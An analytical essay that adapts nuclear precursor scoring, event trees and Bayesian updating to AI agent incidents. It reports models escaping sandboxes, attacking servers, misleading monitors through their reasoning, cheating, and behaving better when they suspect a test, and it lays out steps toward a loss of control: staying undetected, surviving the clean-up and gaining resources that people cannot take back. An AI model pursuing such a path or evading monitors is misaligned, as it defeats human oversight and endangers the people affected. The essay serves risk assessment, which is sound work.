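A real accident can add a third count. Suppose one of the 100 faults occurs during an outage and causes an accident. The analyst scores that fault as 1, but the other 99 still get 0.01 each, so the faults add up to 1.99, and the outages bring the total to nearly 3. Basin and colleagues report that INPO made a similar objection to the first study, which had added an actual accident to the probabilities of accidents that had not happened. Minarick and Kukielka had approximately corrected for multiple counting, but Three Mile Island still contributed about half of their estimate.

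The simplest correction in this example is to add up only the faults or only the outages. Cooke and Goossens, Bier, and Abramson each developed an alternative to the plain sum in the late 1980s or early 1990s. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a 1998 conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares their estimates with the plain sum for precursors from 1990 to 1993 to find out how much the plain sum's upward bias matters in practice. Such a comparison can show how far the estimates differ but not which is most accurate, because nobody knows the true accident rate.

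Other researchers use Bayesian methods instead of adding scores. Lewis (1984), in *Precursors in Bayesian Estimation of Core-Melt Probability*, multiplies the chance of a precursor by the chance that the rest of the system then fails. He starts with estimates from the Reactor Safety Study and updates them with the number of precursors observed. Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, develop a Bayesian method for estimating an accident rate from precursor data.

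Double counting matters much less when ranking events. The NRC needs to score broken safeguards as well as initiating events, because otherwise the problems at Davis-Besse in 2002 would have had no score. It only has to avoid treating the two kinds of score as if they covered separate accidents when it adds them up.

A single score can also count something twice. In the NRC's plant models, a diesel generator is already out for maintenance about 1.5% of the time. Suppose generator A was broken for 15 days, and generator B was in maintenance for seven of them. The 1.5% average covers only about five hours of maintenance in 15 days, so the analyst has to enter the seven days explicitly. For the other eight days, the analyst must also set generator B as available. Otherwise the score would include both the real maintenance and the average allowance for it.

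The total can be too low as well as too high. In *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue that estimates of core damage are too optimistic when they rest on the usual assumption that faults are no more likely when safeguards are down than at other times. If faults in the example above arrived five times as often while the backup was down, perhaps because maintenance work caused some of them, the 10 years of outages would bring five accidents instead of one. An analyst who gave every fault a score of 0.01 would still expect about one.

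### What the method needs

Sattison lists several conditions for a successful precursor program, including a reliable supply of reports. Nuclear regulators started with an advantage because the law already required operators to report safety problems. An industry without such a law has to give companies some incentive to take part, because they are reluctant to disclose commercial secrets and fear the consequences. Even with the law, the NRC's reports are incomplete. Operators do not usually have to report the failure of one part of a system if a duplicate still works, so analysts can miss overlapping faults.

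A program also needs a risk model good enough to show how an incident could have become an accident. The first study used general event trees for two types of reactor and four initiating events. By 1994 analysts had 75 plant-specific models for a little over 100 reactors. Even with several years of experience, they could not score every event. In 1990 the program identified 28 precursors, but it listed another 53 events as potentially significant and either impractical to analyze or lacking enough information. Sattison points out that unscored events can still be useful, because an event that does not fit the model may be a sign that the model is incomplete. A loss of feedwater at the Oyster Creek plant in May 1979 was among the first study's ten highest-scoring precursors, yet an unpublished risk study of that plant had left out that sequence of events.

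Sattison also wants the reporting rules, screening criteria and methods to stay the same from year to year, but the program has often changed them. In 1987, for example, it moved events that scored below 1 in a million out of the main results, which cut that year's count of precursors from 63 to 33. Because of such changes, Sattison thinks it would be wrong to work out an overall trend in risk from the program's reports.

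The NRC is more willing to draw conclusions and finds a statistically significant fall in the rate of precursors between 1969 and 2023. It acknowledges that the early screening rules probably missed some precursors, which would make the true fall larger. But the simplified calculations that analysts used until 1992 may have overstated some early scores. Changes in method probably can't explain all of the drop in significant precursors, from 41 before 1980 to four since 1986, but they make it hard to say how much safer the plants have become.

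## Scoring an AI agent incident with an event tree

A forecaster can score an AI incident the way nuclear analysts score a near miss, but there is no tested model of how such an incident becomes a catastrophe, so the final score is too uncertain to use as a probability. Scoring is still worthwhile because the forecaster has to name the steps that would lead from the incident to a catastrophe and find out which of them anyone has measured.

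### Four steps from a breakout to a catastrophe

Take an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. The initiating event is that a group of agents gets out of its test environment and takes over another company's servers. Before that became a catastrophic loss of control, at least four more things would probably have to happen:

1. The agents stay undetected long enough to prepare for a human response.
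2. They survive the clean-up, because staff miss something that still works.
3. They draw in later models, so that agents the developer starts afterwards join them.
4. They gain resources that people cannot take back, such as computing power that nobody can switch off.

The conditional probability of catastrophe is the product of the four chances, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened. To use invented numbers, if each step has a 0.1 chance, the result is 1 in 10,000. If each has a 0.5 chance, it is 1 in 16, so a fivefold increase in each estimate raises the result 625-fold. On the nuclear scale, 1 in 10,000 would be an ordinary precursor, while 1 in 16 would be among the worst events on record.

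The nuclear rules help with some of the inputs. Hugging Face's monitoring caught the July intrusion after about two days, but the rules don't lower a barrier's failure probability because it worked once, so the analyst still has to estimate how often the monitoring would miss an intrusion. A barrier that failed gets a failure probability of 1, but that rule is harder to apply here. Material that the first agents left behind outlasted their shutdown, and agents running on a different model found and used it. An analyst could therefore set the probabilities for both the clean-up step and the later-models step to 1. With the other two steps at 0.1, the score rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

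Another analyst could reply that OpenAI had not yet attempted a thorough clean-up, and that using what was left behind is very different from joining a campaign. That seems the better reading, but it depends on how much survival the step requires. The analyst should write down that requirement before looking at the incident. Some evidence fits neither reading. Wijk and colleagues found that many more agents joined the message board as OpenAI launched new batches on July 10 and 11. Those agents ran on the same two models as the earlier ones, so their joining is weak evidence about whether a later model would join.

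### When one cause weakens every barrier

Multiplying the same number four times assumes that the analyst knows how strong the barriers are. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that all four are weak for the same reason, in which case every step has a 0.5 chance. Otherwise the barriers are sound, and every step has a 0.1 chance. The conditional probability of catastrophe is then:

0.2 × 0.5⁴ + 0.8 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0126, or about 1.3%

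Each of the four steps has an average probability of 0.18. An analyst who treats the steps as independent and multiplies these averages gets 0.18⁴, or about 0.1%, which is 12 times too low.

The error arises because each step that goes badly is evidence that the barriers are weak. At the start, the agents have an 18% chance of staying undetected. If they do, their chance of surviving the clean-up is 32%, and the chances for the last two steps are 44% and 49%. Multiplying the four numbers gives the correct 1.3%, so an ordinary event tree can handle a common cause as long as the analyst raises the later probabilities.

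The same calculation can be drawn as a Bayesian network, a graphical model whose arcs represent dependencies between events (*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025). Here, one hidden node for the general state of the barriers would have an arc to each of the four steps.

AI risk modelers usually assume that steps are independent and can rarely justify the assumption, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection, so one jump in ability could weaken several barriers at once. But estimating the links between steps is laborious, because four steps have six pairs that could be related, and ten steps have 45.

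Anthropic measured one such link, between Claude Mythos 5's restraint and the monitor checking its actions. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it was given the model's reasoning, which misled it, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed it the actions and their results.

Barriers can also weaken together because of the people who maintain them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes "correlated control drift" at an imaginary AI company. Over several months, staff grant exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while agents write more and more code. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and reduce the margin of safety. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents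 and have not confirmed that this happens at any real company.

### Running the incident again

AI developers can put a model back in the same situation as many times as they like, whereas nobody can restage the Browns Ferry fire to measure how often the operators would find the right valve. Anthropic reran situations this way for its September assessment, using two methods.

In the simpler method, Anthropic restarted a model from a chosen point in the record of a real incident, sometimes after editing what the model saw. The most useful result concerns the internal research model that broke into a company's systems, recognized that the company was real and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. Under the nuclear rule, the event tree should therefore assign the model's restraint a 94.5% chance of failing. Although the model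 stopped in the real incident, this step scores almost as badly as if it had carried on.

The 5.5% chance of stopping covers only ten actions, and what it implies for a longer run depends on whether the model's decisions are independent. If every ten actions carried a separate 5.5% chance, the model would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. If its decisions are closely related, a run that does not stop early may never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

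Reruns can also test a new barrier before anyone relies on it. Anthropic told the research model that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had broken. The model then quit every time within four turns of finding that its target had shut down. A reminder of which systems were in scope worked less well on Mythos 5, which stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

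The other method was to build a whole simulated incident, using an automated auditor that creates the surroundings and responds to the model's actions. Anthropic tried three scenarios:

- a misconfigured hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope
- coding tasks that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox
- a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, including a message board where other agents had left instructions

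In the hacking exercise, a run counted as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted a malicious file, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Anthropic reports 150 runs of this scenario, apparently for each model.

| Claude model | Severe harm in hacking exercise | Tried to leave sandbox | Attacked simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
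| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |

With 150 runs, chance could move Mythos 5's 82% by about 6 points either way, so it was clearly worse than the others in the hacking exercise. The difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 could be due to chance. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 performed worst across all the replications, but its chart shows that Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often.

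The zeros in the last column are some evidence about the third step in the event tree, since these models could have found other agents' instructions and followed them. Anthropic also tested a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in settings that encourage cheating, and it carried out the attack 38% of the time. This suggests that training can greatly change the probability at this step. Anthropic does not give the number of runs, but the error bar on the 38% extends from about 26% to 52%, which would fit roughly 50. If the other models had about as many runs, a zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. All the models tested were Claude models, while most of the July attackers ran on an OpenAI research model that outsiders could not test.

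### What reruns cannot measure

The hardest problem in interpreting the 82% is that the models recognized, or at least suspected, that the situation was fake. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people or bots it met as actors. The rate may therefore be too high for real situations. But Mythos 5 also wrongly treated the actual incident as fake, so we can't simply discount these runs.

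The auditor was also trying to provoke bad behavior, which probably raised the rates. Even a perfect replica would only give the chance of harm once a model has an impossible task and unclear limits. Estimating the risk in ordinary use also requires knowing how often that situation arises, and Anthropic says it doesn't know. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in the rates themselves, because AI graders classified most of the results and grading errors tend to affect both sides of a comparison.

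Running the same scenario more times would give a more precise answer about that scenario, but no information about scenarios that nobody has thought to build. Before the incidents, for example, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated.

Rerunning a model also doesn't test how staff respond. Whether the July agents stayed undetected depended partly on how OpenAI's employees had handled an alert in June and how Hugging Face's systems handled warnings over a weekend. A company would need drills to measure those responses. For example, it could plant harmless leftovers in its own systems and count how many a clean-up team finds. Nobody can run a comparable test of whether a future model would gain resources that people cannot take back, because the model does not exist yet and a realistic test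 might be dangerous.

### A path that nobody has checked

Carlucci and colleagues considered scoring loss of control step by step but decided against it. They argue that every stage of the calculation fails because there is no agreed way to divide the path into steps, no catastrophe has occurred that could provide a base rate, and tests of what models are inclined to do are too immature to supply the inputs.

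Jackson and colleagues compare loss of control with cyberattacks by people who use AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* combines how often attacks begin, the chance that each step succeeds and the harm that results. Modelers of cyberattacks can take the steps from a standard public catalogue of attackers' methods and draw on decades of records. According to Jackson and colleagues, no equivalent catalogue exists for loss of control.

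Also, no one can check the result against past events, the way insurers can compare a flood model with flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI catastrophes have not happened and that near misses are poorly documented. The summer's investigations have improved the documentation somewhat.

Nuclear analysts also built their first event trees before any commercial reactor had suffered severe core damage, but they had records of how often pumps and valves fail, and they could use physics to predict what would happen to a core without water. Reruns are beginning to provide similar data for the early steps of the AI tree, but nothing comparable exists for the last step. The objection therefore invalidates the final number but not the measured branches.

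Catastrophe might also come by a path that is not in the tree. For instance, people might come to depend on agents so heavily that nobody dared to switch them off, in which case the agents would never need to survive a clean-up. Jackson and colleagues infer that many current estimates are lower bounds, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. That is true only if the probabilities on the paths they cover are not too high. An analyst who enters 0.5 at four branches where the right figure is 0.1 overstates the probability of that path 625-fold, which could easily outweigh everything missing from the tree.

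### Agents that try another way

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI differs in a basic way from the systems engineers usually assess, because an AI model may look for and find weaknesses its designers did not know about, which a pump does not do. An AI model is also harder to divide into parts. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, find the failure rate of each, and combine them.

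Repeated attempts can have a large effect on an event tree. Suppose a barrier stops 99% of attempts, again an invented figure. It has a 1% chance of failing against an agent that tries once, and a 63% chance of failing at least once against an agent that makes 100 different and independent attempts. If hundreds of agents share what they learn, their attempts are no longer independent, and later attempts may be more likely to succeed.

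Jackson and colleagues describe most current risk models as snapshots of a fixed attack against a fixed defense. Modelers could add how attackers and defenders respond to each other, but each addition requires more estimates, and good ones are already scarce. The alternative is to keep the tree simple and replace it often. In a laboratory's own worksheet, I would label every branch probability with the model's name and a date, because a rate measured on Opus 4.7 in the spring is a poor guide to a model released in the autumn.

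### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Some safety engineers object to event trees altogether. They think many accidents come from interactions between parts that are all working as designed, so analysts who look for a chain of failures will miss these accidents.

The best-known version of this view is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed. It treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, gives instructions to a process and receives information back. An accident happens when the controls fail to keep the process within safe limits, whether or not any part is broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI system could behave exactly as its developers trained it to and still contribute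 to an accident.

The method that goes with this theory is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, work out how each instruction could be unsafe, and describe what might cause it to be. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that STPA is also useful for systems already in operation.

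Carlucci and colleagues applied it to an imaginary company that uses an AI agent to write code. One unsafe instruction they found was a stop order that comes too late. This can happen even if the monitoring works and the staff make the right decision, because the signal waits in a queue or approval takes too long. They also looked at what real developers publish about their safety arrangements. These documents mention a power to pause or restrict a model but don't name who holds it, although the companies may well have settled this internally.

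After OpenAI's alert of June 27, the on-call staff let the run continue, which fits this account. An event tree records this as a failure of human response and gives it a probability. An STPA analyst would ask what the staff could see, what they thought the rules were, and whether they had the authority to stop the run. Those questions are more likely than a probability to lead to a fix.

The systems methods also have weaknesses. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards. Barrett and colleagues did not fully address systems with several AI agents or models that modify themselves, so their framework would need extending to cover the July attack. The methods also list hazards without ranking them. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank theirs because estimates based on public information would give "a false impression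 of quantitative grounding".

A developer can use both approaches, because STPA is better at finding the steps and shared causes that belong in the tree, especially delays and gaps in authority, while an event tree is better at showing how much each of them matters. The tree is least suitable for a gradual loss of control, because it needs an initiating event and there may not be one.

### Bands and warning levels

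Analysts who cannot give a precise probability have two main alternatives. Wisakanto and colleagues propose the first in their version of probabilistic risk assessment, the family of methods that includes event trees. Assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. To miss fewer paths, they work through a structured list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and access instead of starting from familiar disasters. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

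Giving each step a range of probabilities shows how uncertain the final estimate is. If each of the four steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the product lies between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. Unrelated errors would partly cancel out, making the extremes unlikely, but an analyst who is too optimistic about one barrier may well be too optimistic about all of them. The written assumptions may be more useful than the result, because two people who disagree can use them to find which step they disagree about.

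The second alternative is to use warning levels instead of probabilities. The Institute for Security and Technology bases its levels from 0 to 5 on seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift in behavior. Level 3 includes cases where one system shows two or more indicators. The criteria for Level 4 include three or more indicators in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm. The scale also marks the point after which people cannot restore a system to a safe state without destructive measures.

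The levels are easier to apply than an event tree, but they leave a lot of room for disagreement, as the July attack shows. The attack began in a controlled evaluation, which suggests Level 1. It also caused measurable harm, and agents acquired resources without permission and altered records of their actions, which points toward Level 4. The institute later put three of the summer's incidents at Level 2.

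One problem is that the scale combines how common a behavior is with how serious it is, and takes little account of the barriers that remained. Two incidents with identical behavior would get the same level even if one agent had no way to do further damage and the other was one step from disaster. The scale is meant to help governments and companies agree on when to respond, and a rough category may be enough for that. Its creators warn that catastrophe could come by unforeseen routes, that systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that events may move too fast for people to contain. They declined in their February paper to say which level the world had reached.

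### Ranking incidents and repairs

An analyst can sometimes rank incidents without knowing their probabilities. If two incidents would both have needed the same final step, the unknown probability of that step multiplies both scores equally and doesn't change which is higher. The ranking is reliable when one incident was at least as bad as the other at every step.

The Mythos 5 incident passes this test, or comes close, when compared with the Opus 4.7 incident. Both went unnoticed for up to about three months. Mythos 5 reached more systems, and in reruns it mostly ignored hints that its target was real. Opus 4.7 was easier to deter. A notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which it accessed the real company's site from 69% to 23%, and in most of those remaining reruns it only read information.

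Opus 4.7 is harder to compare with the July attack on Hugging Face. It went undetected for much longer, but the July agents were far more numerous and left behind material that later agents used. The July attack probably still ranks higher, because each of Anthropic's runs ended after 10 to 34 hours of active work, so for most of the three undetected months no agent was running that could have exploited the delay. This ranking depends on how the steps in the tree interact, and another analyst could give more weight to detection.

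Developers may care more about ranking repairs. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions and checking whether they produce the same ranking. If they do, developers can have some confidence in it even when the models' risk estimates differ widely.

The models need to differ in their assumptions, though, because models that all treat barrier failures as independent can agree and still be wrong. In the earlier illustration, there was a 20% chance that all the barriers were weak. Suppose one repair halves that chance, and another cuts the failure rate of sound barriers from 0.1 to 0.05. Either repair lowers the average chance that a barrier fails from 0.18 to 0.14, so an analyst who assumes independence would consider them equally good. With the common cause included, the first repair cuts the risk of catastrophe by about half and the second by less than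 1%.

Putting a number on a single branch is defensible if someone has measured it under conditions close to the ones that matter, as with the share of an agent's actions that a monitor flags. The product of all four steps does not meet that standard, and it would be a mistake to write a threshold for it into law, as the NRC does with its 1 in 1,000 threshold for reports to Congress. Jackson and colleagues similarly distinguish between setting a threshold, which may need a cautious upper bound, and choosing what to fix first, for which a rough direction can be enough.

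## How far a near miss should move a forecast

An incident that ends harmlessly is evidence both that incidents happen, which should raise a forecast of catastrophe, and that something tends to stop them, which should lower it. A simple statistical model shows which effect is larger and what that depends on.

### Two unknowns

Suppose incidents happen at an average rate of λ a year, and each has a chance p of becoming a catastrophe. Incidents that don't become catastrophes are near misses. The catastrophe rate is λ × p, but the forecaster knows neither number and must start with a spread of plausible values for each.

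Statisticians often describe an unknown rate with a Gamma distribution and an unknown probability with a Beta distribution, because both are easy to update. Each has two settings, which work like imaginary past experience:

- With Gamma(α, β), the forecaster's idea of λ carries as much weight as having seen α incidents in β years.
- With Beta(a, b), the forecaster's idea of p carries as much weight as having seen a incidents become catastrophes and b end harmlessly.

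Then T years pass, with n near misses and no catastrophe. The forecaster adds this real experience to the imaginary experience, which gives α + n incidents in β + T years, and b + n harmless endings. The number of catastrophes, a, stays the same. Multiplying the two averages gives:

expected catastrophe rate = (α + n) ÷ (β + T) × a ÷ (a + b + n)

The first fraction is the expected number of incidents a year, and the second is the expected chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe. Every near miss adds one to the numerator of the first fraction and the denominator of the second.

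The table shows the expected number of catastrophes per year, given one year of observation and with α and β both set to 1. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Starting belief about p | No near misses | 10 near misses | 100 near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No idea, so all values are equally likely: Beta(1, 1) | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 1% on average, from solid knowledge of the barriers: Beta(1, 99) | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
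| 1% on average, as a guess: Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The forecaster in the top row would make almost the same forecast after 10 near misses as after 100. More incidents imply a higher incident rate, but each harmless ending is also evidence that the barriers work, and the two effects almost cancel out.

The forecaster in the middle row has good independent reasons to think that about 1 incident in 100 gets past every barrier. After 100 incidents that end harmlessly, the forecaster lowers that estimate only to 0.5%, while the expected number of incidents rises a hundredfold, so the forecast rises 50-fold.

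The bottom row starts from the same 1%, but the forecaster gives that figure no more weight than a single observed incident, so the forecast doesn't move at all. A large number of near misses is very alarming if the forecaster knows how often the barriers fail, but less so if the low failure rate was only a guess.

In general, another near miss raises the forecast if a + b is larger than α and lowers it if a + b is smaller. A forecaster who knew the incident rate well and the barriers poorly would therefore lower the forecast after a near miss. With α and β both at 100 and a uniform belief about p, the expected catastrophe rate is 0.50 after a year without incidents and 0.09 after a year with ten near misses.

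For AI agents, knowledge of the barriers is mostly closer to the bottom row. An event tree can give an average for p, but that average deserves little weight because the tree's last branches are guesses. A forecaster should probably not change the forecast much when the number of recorded incidents doubles. Learning how a particular barrier failed can be more useful than many additional incidents, because what the forecaster lacks is knowledge of the barriers.

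These results are expected rates, not probabilities. The 0.25 in the top row corresponds to about a 19% chance of at least one catastrophe in the following year, because the average includes cases with several catastrophes. When the rate is small, the rate and the probability are nearly equal.

### Where the simple model goes wrong

The formula assumes that learning about λ tells the forecaster nothing about p. This is doubtful, because a careless company may have both more incidents and worse barriers. Suppose a company is equally likely to be careful, with 1 incident a year and a 0.1% chance that each becomes a catastrophe, or careless, with 10 incidents a year and a 5% chance. After a year with ten near misses, the company is almost certainly careless, and the expected catastrophe rate is 0.5 a year. A forecaster who updated λ and p separately would get about 0.2, because they would treat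 the ten harmless outcomes as evidence of good barriers.

It is also hard to decide how far one company's record applies to another. Pooling all the records assumes that the companies are identical, and keeping them apart leaves too little data on each. Yang, Khan and Lye (2013) compromise in *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* by treating the settings of the starting distribution as uncertain, which lets sources of data differ and still inform one another. When they applied this method to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, its estimates responded more to changes in precursor data than those of the conventional Bayesian method.

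That sensitivity is an advantage only if the precursor data are good. If one AI company publishes its incidents and another doesn't, the difference in openness may appear in a hierarchical model's estimates as a difference in safety.

### Incidents that the forecaster expected

Many people who worried about AI before 2026 expected agents to break out of tests eventually. By Bayes' rule, an event they already expected should hardly change their minds.

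Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the world is on a high-risk path. At least one serious incident in a year is 95% likely on that path and 78% likely on a low-risk one. An incident should raise the estimate only to 12%, while a year without one should lower it to about 2.5%.

The forecast would fall much further without an incident than it would rise with one, because the forecaster expects an incident with a probability of about 80%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel exactly.

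Small rises add up. If each year has an incident and the years are independent, the estimate reaches 23% after five years. But the forecaster has to make each small rise when the incident happens, even if it was "expected", and can't jump to 23% after the first one.

This calculation uses only the fact that something happened. The number of incidents carries more information, provided they are independent. The 95% and 78% above are what the Poisson distribution gives for an average of 3 incidents a year on the high-risk path and 1.5 on the low-risk path. With those rates, the forecaster should move from 10% to:

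- 5% after exactly one incident
- 17% after three
- 86% after eight

There were eight known break-ins and similar incidents in 2026, but six involved the same contractor. Counting those six as one gives three incidents and lowers the estimate from 86% to 17%. In this example, the choice of what to count changes the estimate much more than an incident does, since an incident only raises it from 10% to 12%.

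Forecasters can also fool themselves about what they expected. After an incident, they can easily believe that it was 78% likely even in a safe world, and so leave their forecast unchanged. They can just as easily decide that it could only have happened in a dangerous world. The only real protection is to write down beforehand what will count as an incident and how likely one would be in a safe world and in a dangerous one.

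Writing down details also helps. "An agent leaves its test environment" may have been likely on either path, while "an agent recognizes that its target is real and continues" was perhaps much less likely on the safer one. Anthropic's change of diagnosis between July and September depended on details like the second, so it could reasonably change its forecast in September although no new break-in had happened since its July report.

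### Credit for a repair

After an incident, a developer fixes the fault and naturally wants the forecast to fall. The first step is to estimate how much of the risk the repair removes:

reduction in risk = share of the risk that passes through the fault × share of those cases the repair stops

If 60% of the risk went through one badly designed service and the new version stops 90% of attempts, the risk falls by 54%. A forecaster who had doubled the estimate after the incident would then lower it to 92% of the original figure.

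Both shares are easy to overestimate. OpenAI's repair of its package service in early July 2026 deserved very little credit, because agents had a new message board there within two days of testing resuming.

The UK AI Security Institute's repairs covered more of the path. After its own incident, it paused its riskiest hacking tests, and it resumed most of its testing around the start of October. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter limits on internet access, which make it harder for an agent to reach outsiders; live monitoring of tests, which makes staff more likely to notice if it tries; and a review of how the institute designs tests, which may remove some of the agent's reasons to try. Anthropic made similar repairs. *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists live monitoring,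 stronger sandboxes and stricter controls on training.

Repairs to several barriers deserve more credit than an equally good repair to one, as long as the repaired barriers don't share a weakness. Because both organizations announced these repairs themselves, a forecaster should wait for a test, such as a drill or a replay of the original incident, before giving full credit.

### One fault suggests others

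A fault that has come to light is also evidence about the faults that haven't. Suppose a test system comes from either a careful team, whose systems have 1 hidden fault on average, or a careless team, whose systems have 9. The forecaster thinks the two are equally likely and so expects 5 faults. Each fault has a 20% chance of causing an incident during the year, and the developer repairs every fault that does. The expected number left at the end of the year depends on how many came to light:

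| Faults found and repaired | Chance that the team is careless | Expected faults remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 65% | 4.9 |
| 2 | 94% | 6.8 |

In this invented example, finding and repairing one fault barely changes the estimate. After two perfect repairs, the forecaster should be more worried than at the start of the year, even though the system now has two fewer faults.

The effect would be weaker if the forecaster already knew how careful the team was. If the team were known to be the careless one, the forecaster would expect 7.2 faults to remain however many had been found. The effect would also be weaker if the developer had found the faults by searching hard, since a thorough search turns up more faults in any system. A company that finds three problems in an audit shouldn't look worse than one that never did an audit.

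A search after the incident can therefore restore some of the lost confidence. Anthropic's first review missed a fourth incident, which is what one would expect if one fault suggests others. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a much wider second search found no other case as severe. Finding nothing similar in a wide search lowers the expected number of similar past incidents, but it does much less to rule out a hidden fault that has not yet caused one.

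### From 39% to 3%

Developers can also correct a behavior by training the next model differently. The best evidence that this has worked comes from tests in which Anthropic weakens a sandbox and checks whether the model exploits the weakness.

*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in a test of more than 1,800 scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 used material from outside the sandbox 39% of the time, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The roughly twelvefold drop from Mythos 5 is too large to be chance, though chance could easily explain the difference between the two newer models.

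*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a second test, in which models do routine tasks in weakened sandboxes. Outside each sandbox is something that would help the model finish, such as a password, a file or an imitation of an internet service. Siren combines 26 kinds of sandbox with different tasks and pressures to make over 1,700 scenarios, and nothing in them gives the model permission to leave.

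The newest models still reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but they misused what they found much less often than earlier models did. In 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5 used what it found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 0.6% to 1.6% for the newest models. In an event tree, the second barrier, which prevents misuse, has become much stronger, although the first, which prevents reaching outside, is still weak.

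Siren also gives unusually direct evidence of how much a repair should lower a forecast. Faisal reports that naming the type of sandbox and stating six rules about its boundaries made the models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. After a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on actions were added, the models reached outside in at most 3.7% of scenarios, and misuse fell to zero in five of the six models.

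Even zero in 1,700 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 570. That figure assumes the scenarios are independent, but they share 26 sandboxes. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also used Siren to tune the automatic check, so the check may do worse on situations that Siren doesn't contain. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), Anthropic warns that the results are not probabilities for real use and that the safeguards can't replace a properly configured sandbox.

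### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, so good test results may not carry over. Monitoring during real use may not make up for this. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor appear to be weakening.

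The model's misbehavior rate could be much higher than the overall 3.1% in scenarios it believed were real. If it suspected a test in 90% of scenarios and always behaved well when it did, it would have misbehaved in 31% of the rest, and most of the improvement on Mythos 5's 39% would disappear. If it suspected a test in half of them, the figure would be 6.2%, still a large improvement.

The evidence on how models behave when they suspect a test is mixed. The most worrying result comes from a LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. In it, peralice (2026) reports adding one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2), but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1.

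This was a quick study of a single environment, and its author calls it very tentative. If awareness had the same effect on the sandbox test, the 3.1% would have been about 15% without it, which is still well below 39%. But that assumes the sandbox scenarios made it as obvious as the added line did that the model was being tested.

By contrast, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use, and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and the effect depended on whether the stated purpose was correct.

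A model's behavior may therefore depend more on what it thinks a test measures than on whether it notices the test. Mythos 5 often treated its surroundings as a simulation in which attacks were harmless, which probably made it behave worse. If Mythos 5.2 suspects that someone is checking whether it respects boundaries, that suspicion would make it behave better. The drop from 39% to 3% could then overstate the improvement, because the first figure would be too high and the second too low.

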